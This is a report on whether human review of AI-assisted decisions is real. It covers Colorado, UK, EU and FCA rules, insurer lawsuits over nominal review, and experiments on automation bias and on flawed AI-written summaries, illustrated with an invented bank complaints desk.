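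The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Under Rule 6.3, that person must have done "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is automated decision-making technology). They must also have had "the time reasonably necessary", the authority to carry out their own review and expertise in the subject. An example in the rules describes a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply picks whoever the tool ranked first and reviews no other material.

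The rules also accept evidence that the employer has overridden the tool's output. This evidence is useful but easy to manufacture. A company could produce plenty of it by telling managers to reject every fiftieth recommendation, which wouldn't improve its decisions. Reasons written at the time of the decision that refer to something in the candidate's file would be much harder to fake in bulk.

If the presumption stands, the law and its deadlines apply to the tool, but this does not establish whether anyone discriminated. Staney reports that a rejected candidate must receive, within 30 days, a disclosure explaining the tool's part in the decision, and further information within 15 days of asking for it. If the candidate asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in that review, so a second recruiter can't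 start from the tool's summary.

Enforcement may take a while. The rules were not formally final in early December, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation. A court order in a challenge by xAI, an AI company, has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that companies have no firm basis for planning. The Attorney General's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" but did not define them.

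California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes California's and Colorado's thresholds as vastly different. California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a person's decision. To stay outside them, a company needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is closer to the UK's than to Colorado's, because merely seeing a score creates no presumption.

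### What a firm would have to show

The tests differ in their legal effects but require much the same evidence. The table sets out what each one expects of the reviewer.

| | UK Article 22A and ICO guidance | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Colorado Rule 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Real consideration of each case before the decision takes effect | No stated minimum, but the organisation must support its overseers | The time reasonably necessary for an independent review |
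| Information | The output, plus enough of the file to judge whether it is appropriate | An understanding of the system's limits and how to interpret its output | Substantial information other than the output |
| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system and its risks | Necessary competence and training | Expertise in the subject |
| Authority | Authority and discretion to alter the decision | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority to carry out an independent review |

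At the invented bank, authority is the easiest of these to document, because the bank can write into the job description that analysts may reject any draft. It is also the easiest to undermine. If analysts must clear 60 letters a day and justify each override in writing, but not each approval, they have a good reason not to use that authority.

Time is easier to check. The analyst spent 40 seconds on the widow's case. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough to read 160 words, which might cover the summary and the start of the draft but not a two-page letter as well. The bank could log whether the analyst opened the original, how long it was open, and what they changed. A record that the analyst never opened the original would prove they didn't read it in the system, although they could also open it without reading it.

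The hardest part of the widow's case is the information available to the analyst. Even an analyst who read every word on the screen would not have seen the note of the phone call, because the search never found it. Under the ICO's test, that analyst might well count as meaningfully involved and still approve the wrong outcome. The legal tests depend on whether a person really considered the case, and a person can do that honestly but still be misled by the file.

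### What the ICO found in recruitment

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO still concluded that many of the employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

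In one case study in the report, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

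So the same manager can be meaningfully involved in one decision and not in the next, even on the same afternoon. The candidates the tool has marked down miss out on a proper review, though they most need someone to check the tool. Average review time would hide this. If the manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and five seconds on each of 80 red ones, the average is still just over two minutes per candidate.

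Analysts on a complaints desk could develop a similar pattern, reading carefully when the tool recommends paying a customer, because the bank's money is at stake, and skimming when it recommends rejection. The bank should therefore report reading time and overrides separately for each recommended outcome. It should do the same for letters with and without a flag, since an analyst may treat a missing flag much as the hiring manager treats a red score.

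The ICO also does not count choosing the weights behind a suitability score as human involvement in a particular decision. People choose those weights long before any candidate applies. The same applies to the bank's lawyers if they approve the tool's instructions in January and never see the letters it drafts in June.

In another of its examples, the ICO accepts that the human review is real. A tool analyses interview answers and ranks the candidates. A recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, considers other material such as CVs, and decides on each person. This takes longer, and the ICO acknowledges that employers buy these tools to reduce human work. It says they can either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. When a single job attracts thousands of applications, the second option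 may be more honest.

### What the FCA has published

The FCA has published less about what counts as proper review. Its October collection of examples, *AI in financial services* (2026), draws on its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems. The collection covers governance and accountability, and operational resilience, as well as vulnerable customers. According to LawFuel, a committee of MPs had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026 because firms found it hard to tell how existing rules applied to AI. The paper is meant to help firms apply those rules, so it does not add a legal test for human approval like the one in Article 22A.

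David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the FCA paper sheds little light on what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone is more positive in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. He highlights the paper's treatment of AI that informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers, which would include many complaint recommendations.

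Firms should still prepare for questions. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the regulator may take action over failings it has detected at more than 200 companies. That number covers AI use generally, so it doesn't show how many firms have analysts who approve drafts unread. LawFuel advises firms to compare each AI use with the FCA's examples and to have evidence ready. A bank that tells the FCA a person checks every letter should expect supervisors to ask how it knows the checks take place.

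### Doctors' signatures in US health insurance

The best-known lawsuits about review in name only concern American health insurers. Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether each test or procedure a doctor billed for matched a diagnosis Cigna accepted for it. If it didn't, the system prepared a denial for a Cigna doctor to sign. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds.

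At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were not reviewing individual patients' records in any ordinary sense.

Cigna responds that PxDx is simple software for matching codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. Because the check takes place after treatment, Cigna says, nobody is denied care. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a machine practised medicine, but a weaker one to a patient who received a bill. It also doesn't explain the purpose of the doctor's signature.

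Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that they got one from software. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case but let the patients pursue the argument that Cigna had misread its own plans.

The UnitedHealth case is about pressure on reviewers. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company overruled the patients' doctors and used these estimates to cut off care for older people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance for over-65s.

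The health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. Applied to a single predicted stay of 20 days, that limit would allow a difference of about five hours. The lawsuit alleges that employees who strayed from the predictions risked discipline or dismissal. If that is true, even employees who read the files carefully lacked the authority that the UK and Colorado tests require.

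UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and that the company doesn't use it to make coverage decisions. It says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The breach of contract claims went ahead because the insurer had told members in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

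In both cases, the judges decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The surviving arguments depended heavily on what the insurer had promised its customers, so a bank should check its own letters for phrases such as "one of our specialists has carefully reviewed your complaint". The drafting tool can put that sentence in every letter, whether or not a specialist has reviewed the complaint.

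### How common nominal review is

None of this evidence shows how often human review is nominal. The ICO found evidence of nominal review at "many" of some 30 employers, but it did not choose them at random or say what share of their decisions was affected. Its report also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That figure covers people who said they had no reviewer for rejections, so it can't show how often a reviewer approves decisions without reading them.

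Lawsuits are even more selective, because people sue over harm they have noticed and can afford to pursue. The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On these figures, known reversals make up about 0.18% of all denials. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, to 99.98%, if every one of them was wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is likely too high, but the appeals aren't enough to estimate by how much.

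Official statistics also don't show whether reviewers are reading the cases. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The rate could have risen because reviewers stopped reading the cases or because they carefully applied stricter criteria.

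Inspections and lawsuits provide better evidence of how review fails. The ICO's red candidates and Cigna's batches of 50 are specific enough for a bank to look for the same patterns in its own logs. But logs don't reveal every failure, because an analyst can spend ten minutes on a file and still approve a wrong answer. Measuring how often that happens requires knowing in advance which answers are wrong, which researchers can arrange in an experiment.

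## Experiments in which the AI's recommendation is wrong

To measure how often people approve wrong AI recommendations, researchers usually choose cases with known solutions and show participants a recommendation for each. They deliberately make some of the recommendations wrong and count how many of those participants accept.

That count needs a comparison, because people also make mistakes without AI. Suppose the invented bank's analysts approve 30% of wrong drafts. If they would have reached the same wrong outcome on their own in 25% of all the cases with wrong drafts, the tool accounts for only five of the 30 percentage points. The clearest control group therefore handles the same cases without AI. Some researchers instead compare people's answers with those they gave earlier without help, or with those of a group that gets only correct advice. Others keep the wrong advice the same and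 vary whether it seems to come from a machine or a colleague. Percentages from experiments with different comparisons can't be ranked.

### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 US residents through a paid online platform for a task much like checking a draft against a file. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

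Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the reporting rules to see the mistake, they caught only 31%, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Each type of error appeared in only a few tables, so the exact rates may partly depend on which tables were used. At the bank, an analyst would probably notice that a draft refunds £430 instead of £340, but a draft that quotes the right clause and overlooks an exception for bereaved customers would be harder to catch.

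In *Bias in the Loop*, half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work made them reject fewer figures. They missed more wrong ones, as the published abstract notes, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher than the other participants', at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for participants' characteristics. For a complaints desk, accepting a wrong draft is worse than rejecting a correct one, because it can deny a customer her refund, while an unnecessary second look takes only a few minutes. Requiring analysts to justify only their rejections in writing probably makes them accept more wrong drafts.

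Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a questionnaire about AI and automation. Those who liked AI less caught more of the wrong figures. They also rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, since attitudes were not assigned at random and sceptics may differ in other ways. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Neither did whether the figures in the first three tables were all correct or all wrong.

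The experiment by Beck and colleagues shows which errors people miss, but not how many of those errors they would have made by themselves, because no group worked without AI suggestions.

### Doctors with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

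Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. These scores average six cases, only three of which had errors in the flawed advice. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI didn't prevent this loss. This trial also lacked an unaided group, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

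In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists, nearly all of them doctors, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each specialist judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI that performed well on about half the images and poorly on the rest. The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires.

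In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, a specialist who had been right alone switched to the wrong side of the 25% line when given a wrong AI estimate. The rate must be higher among cases where the specialist had been right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where the specialist had been wrong alone or the AI was right. Some of the 38 switches may also be ordinary inconsistency, since no group made the estimates twice without AI to show how often specialists change their answers anyway.

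In another 29 assessments, specialists who had been wrong followed a correct AI estimate. So the moves across the line did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI reduced the average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure. As in Skitka's flight simulator, looking only at the average would miss the new mistakes.

Specialists judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. They went from right to wrong 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This is weak evidence because there were so few cases, but it fits the finding that, across all the images, specialists moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were short of time.

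### The same mistake from a colleague

People might accept a wrong recommendation because a machine made it, or simply because it is already on the page. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated these explanations in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher reviewed one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The work deserved either 8, which made the 5 harsh, or 2, which made it lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system.

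A teacher who left the suggested grade unchanged would be three points away from the fair one. When the suggested grade was harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points away on average if it came from a colleague and 1.58 if it came from AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points to that distance, an increase of 22%. When the suggested grade was lenient, teachers ended up 1.93 points away on average with a colleague's grade and 1.81 with AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

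Teachers were further from the fair grade when the error was lenient than when it was harsh, whoever had supposedly made it. The direction of the error therefore mattered more than the label saying who gave the grade. The label did matter for harsh grades, perhaps because teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers who rated the AI grader as more able tended to leave more of its harsh mark in place, but they gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

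The draft rejecting the widow's complaint is a harsh error, so if the pattern carries over, an analyst would be more likely to let it stand when it came from the tool than when it came from a colleague. However, an analyst has different loyalties from a teacher, because a refund costs the bank money while a higher grade costs nobody anything.

### People also ignore good advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite problem, in which people gain little from a model that could give them better answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to the review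 *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors who had the model may have rejected good answers, or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance. The fact-checkers in the later experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also moved too little towards the AI's estimates. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams assessed whether social science research could be reproduced, and those with AI help did no better than those without it.

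A habit of moving almost halfway towards the AI's estimate, whatever its quality, can look like over-reliance in an experiment with bad advice and under-use in one with good advice. In the pathology experiment, the final estimate gave the AI a weight of 0.44 and the specialist's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was lower when its estimate was poor, but never zero. Suppose a specialist thinks 20% of the cells are tumour cells and the AI's estimate is 40%. The specialist would end up at about 29%. If the true figure is 20%, the specialist has deferred too much and crossed the 25% line, but if it is 40%, the specialist has deferred too little.

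People adjust when they see an AI fail, but not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the observed success rate to continue would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Success also depended on the participant's own instructions to the tool, which could justify somewhat lower bids, but between one failure and five the average bid fell by only six cents while the tool's apparent value fell by 20.

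### When human work lowers the quality

An analyst can also make a good draft worse. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers complete professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Experts graded the results out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. The best models scored above 6 working alone, but people who used them averaged about 4.35, no better than people who used much weaker models.

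Merali concludes that people improved weak models' work and made strong models' work worse. The claim about strong models is an inference, because the models' own grades came from separate answers to the same tasks, and nobody graded the same draft before and after a person edited it. Participants may have edited badly, or they may have asked the model about only part of the task or left out information it needed. Merali also suggests that people stop once the work is good enough. That doesn't fit the pay very well, since a grade of 5 doubled a participant's earnings and the average grade was below 5.

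In an earlier experiment with translators, better models did lead to better finished work. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. The results probably differ from those for consultants because a translation model returns a complete text that a translator can check sentence by sentence, whereas a consultant has to decide what to ask for and how to combine the answers.

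A drafting tool is closer to the translation model because it gives the analyst a complete letter, and an analyst who changes nothing keeps all of its quality. Whether analysts' edits improve the letters is still unknown. A bank could find out cheaply by having experienced complaint handlers grade edited and unedited versions of the same letters without knowing which is which.

### Task, expertise and stakes

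Much of the variation comes from how easily people can verify the advice. In the emissions experiment, the same people in the same setting caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong recommendations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the ratings right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right and the most experienced 45.5%.

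Experience also reduced reliance on the AI in the pathology study. But in an experiment by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), doctors did not override an AI that had wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment, even though they had the information to do so. In a second version, the treatment had no effect, and the doctors did not notice. DHInsights reports that an earlier study with members of the public produced very similar results. The Greek teachers' extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among those with postgraduate degrees and those most confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

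These results are compatible if the expertise that helps is familiarity with the particular judgment. A radiologist who has read mammograms for years can form a view before the AI's suggestion sways her. A medical degree doesn't give anyone that familiarity with an invented treatment, and confidence with computers doesn't help anyone grade an essay. For a complaints desk, this suggests that years of handling complaints help reviewers more than a course on AI would, though none of these experiments compared the two.

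None of these experiments varied how much harm a mistake would do, so the effect of stakes remains unknown. The small bonus for accuracy in the emissions task comes closest to a test, but it is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient or a customer.

### When errors are rare

All of these experiments contained far more wrong advice than a bank would tolerate from a drafting tool.

| Experiment | Cases per person | AI advice that was wrong |
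|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 7 scored | 4 of 7 |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice group | 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Goulas and colleagues, AI-label group | 1 | Every grade |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 20 | Poor on about half |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 50 | 12 of 50 |

This matters because people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn.

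Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people require more evidence before they report one, though they don't become worse at telling a target from its surroundings. On the leading account, they also give up searching sooner. An analyst who has approved 200 sound drafts in a row could easily do both, and dismiss an odd sentence that would have prompted a check a month earlier.

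Adding reviewers may not fix this. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate further, because when most individuals are wrong about a case, a vote tends to confirm the mistake. Two analysts would do better if either could stop a letter, since an error would then have to get past both. The gain would be smaller if both had come to expect clean drafts.

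In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without that feedback, people sometimes became more willing to report a target as targets became rarer. Analysts seldom find out that they approved a wrong letter, so the effect might not apply to them. But the students who missed half the cancerous cells also got no feedback during the main task. The researchers had just told them how many to expect. A manager who announces that the tool is 98% accurate may influence analysts in the same way.

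Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at images, so it is only a reasonable guess that it applies to AI-drafted letters. A more accurate tool can also result in fewer bad letters even if analysts miss a larger share of its errors. If half of 1,000 drafts were wrong and analysts missed 7% of the errors, 35 bad letters would go out. If only ten were wrong and analysts missed 30%, three would. But the bank can't assume that analysts who caught 93% of errors in a pilot with a poor tool will catch the same share with a good one.

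### The hundredth case of the week

In the AI-advice experiments in the table above, nobody judged more than 50 cases, while an analyst may clear 60 letters in a day. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment's ten tables may be too few for fatigue to appear. Their participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others, which could be the start of carelessness or the effect of practice.

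A realistic error rate would make such an experiment very long. If 2% of draft letters are wrong, an analyst has to review about 1,500 to see 30 errors, which takes five weeks at 60 a day. Researchers can rarely keep volunteers that long, so they raise the error rate and shorten the task. This removes two of the conditions most likely to make an analyst stop looking for errors.

Short tasks could also make people look worse at catching errors than they would be at work. Over several months, an analyst may learn that the tool usually gets dates right but often misses phone notes, and start checking the call log first. Participants who see only six or ten cases have little chance to learn this, especially if nobody tells them which answers were wrong.

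The screens also differ. Every table in the emissions task came with the question "Is this correct?", which encourages checking, whereas the bank's analyst sees a finished letter and an approve button. Time pressure in the pathology study came from a countdown on a single image, but the analyst works through a queue that carries over to the next day. She also has a manager and may face a complaint to the ombudsman. Fear of blame might make her read more carefully, or it might make agreeing with the tool feel safer than overruling it.

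The participants could usually find the evidence they needed. The emissions tables contained the right figures and the rules, and the Greek teachers had a list of correct answers. In the widow's case, however, the decisive phone note never appears on the screen. To test for this, an experiment would have to remove a document from the file and see whether anyone asked where it was.

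## Experiments and tests with AI-written summaries and drafts

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a single number or grade to accept or change. The analyst at the invented bank gets a summary and a finished letter, and prose is harder to check. A pathologist who estimates 20% and sees "40%" on the screen notices the disagreement at once. But a summary leaves out much more than it includes, so an analyst can agree with every sentence and still misunderstand the case.

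Finding a false statement in a summary takes much less work than finding an omission. Suppose the widow's letter has 700 words and the summary makes four statements. The analyst can check those by finding four passages, but to learn whether anything important is missing, she has to read the whole letter, which takes about three minutes. Reading all of the 930 or so letters a week without a legal-threat flag would take about 45 hours, which a bank could probably staff. But if the records behind each letter average 40 pages of 400 words, reading them would take more than an hour per case, or roughly 1,000 hours a week.

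People may also edit a draft less when it reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which people with relevant expertise edited abstracts, the short summaries at the start of scientific papers. When participants didn't know who had written an abstract, they changed the AI-written ones less, often because they found them more readable. When they did know, the difference largely disappeared. The effect may therefore be weak at a complaints desk, where an analyst knows that a tool wrote her draft. Participants may also have been right to edit better writing less, since reviewers' decisions to accept or reject didn't depend on the source of the abstract. But an analyst can't tell what a draft leaves out from how well it reads.

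### A case where every check succeeds

Suppose the summary of the widow's letter reads: "Customer disputes £340 in overdraft charges and wants a refund. The bank applied the charges between April and August. The account terms permit them." This leaves out her husband's death, the promise and the solicitor.

Suppose a careful analyst adds up the charges in the account history and gets £340. The dates are right too. She finds the clause that the draft cites in the account terms, and the draft explains it accurately and politely, so she approves it. Rejecting the complaint would be reasonable if these were the only facts.

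A summary can be measured by its support, the share of its statements that the source backs up, and its coverage, the share of important facts in the source that it includes. Support here is 100%. If the five important facts are the charges, the refund request, the death, the promise and the solicitor, coverage is two out of five, or 40%. A supplier who advertises "99% accurate" summaries may be reporting only support.

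Coverage is harder to measure because someone has to decide beforehand which facts matter. The list could start with the bank's triggers and anything a customer says an employee promised. An experienced complaint handler could mark those facts in 200 original letters and count how many appear in the summaries. A separate count for each kind of fact would be more useful than an average, because a tool that includes every sum of money but omits half the bereavements could still score well overall.

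### Doctors who sent faulty replies

The published experiment closest to the work of a complaints desk is probably a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 fictitious patient messages. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the doctor could edit before sending.

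Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

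In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI-drafted responses that contained errors. On average they missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it without any edits. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

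At least 13 doctors missed an error in a draft, and no more than nine sent that draft unedited, so at least four edited it without correcting the error. A bank that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those four as careful reviewers.

The length of the source can't explain these results. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the omission, even though they had each patient's message as well as the draft and the child had textbook symptoms. Comparing the two texts wasn't enough, because the doctors had to notice that a sensible paragraph about stomach viruses answered the wrong question.

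More surprisingly, at least 65% of the doctors missed the typo, while people in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of wrong digits and similar slips. The emissions participants had to judge each figure directly, which may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different people and material.

The simulation had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI, and some doctors might have missed the blood clot or the diabetic emergency anyway. It also included only four errors, so the results depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made doctors less vigilant. That is plausible, though four of the 18 drafts were faulty, a much higher rate than a working system should have.

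Doctors with real patients seem to be choosier about AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending. This is somewhat reassuring about doctors, who were free to ignore the draft and write their own reply, but less so about an analyst who has 60 letters to clear and starts each one with a draft on the screen.

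### Broader claims and a different tone

A summary can misrepresent its source by drawing too broad a conclusion, even if it doesn't invent or omit a whole fact. For example, a paper might report that a drug reduced pain in the people studied, and the summary might state that the drug reduces pain. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked for this by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in between 26% and 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people.

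Models explicitly told to avoid inaccuracies were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as models simply asked for a summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones. All the models tested are now out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a tool bought in late 2026. The result about instructions is still a good reason to test a prompt before relying on it.

The same kind of change could determine the outcome of a complaint. Suppose the bank's policy is that overdraft charges stand "unless an employee has agreed to waive them". A summary that shortens this to "overdraft charges stand" removes the exception the widow's case depends on. The analyst would have to notice that the exception was missing from a rule that looked correct. In the emissions experiment, the errors people missed most often were also those that depended on the rules.

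Summaries can also change how a reader feels about the same facts. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that models' output changed the sentiment of the source text in about 26% of cases. They also found that people given an AI-written summary of a product review were 32% more likely to choose to buy the product than people given the review itself. A decision about a complaint has different consequences from a purchase, but the analyst also judges from a shortened version of what someone else wrote.

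The widow's letter could be summarized as "Customer is unhappy about overdraft charges" or as "Customer reports that the bank broke a promise after her husband's death." An analyst who reads the first summary will probably expect a routine rejection, while one who reads the second will want to find the phone call. Alessa and colleagues also found that models emphasized material from the beginning of the text in about 10% of cases. This is especially risky for letters like hers, which open with the sum in dispute and don't mention the bereavement until page two.

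An Australian test is useful mainly for its method. In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, compared its employees' summaries of five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry with summaries by Llama 2, a model from 2023. Assessors who did not know AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% of the available marks and the AI summaries 47%. They found the AI summaries lacked nuance and emphasis and sometimes contained errors.

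Llama 2 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the 34-point gap no longer means much. But ASIC scored people and software against the same criteria, which also showed that the human summaries were imperfect. A bank could repeat the test on its current tool with a few days' work. It should publish its criteria with the result, because counting wrong facts gives a very different number from counting changes in emphasis. The 9% of summaries that the Home Office found faulty in an asylum pilot can't be compared directly with the 26% or the 73%.

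### Replies that should have been questions

In a Dartmouth study presented in July 2026, researchers built a tool to measure how closely AI drafts matched what doctors would write, and used it on about 146,000 conversations between doctors and more than 10,000 patients. The drafts often ran too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate details and skipped follow-up questions (Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). They also often missed clinical context (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026).

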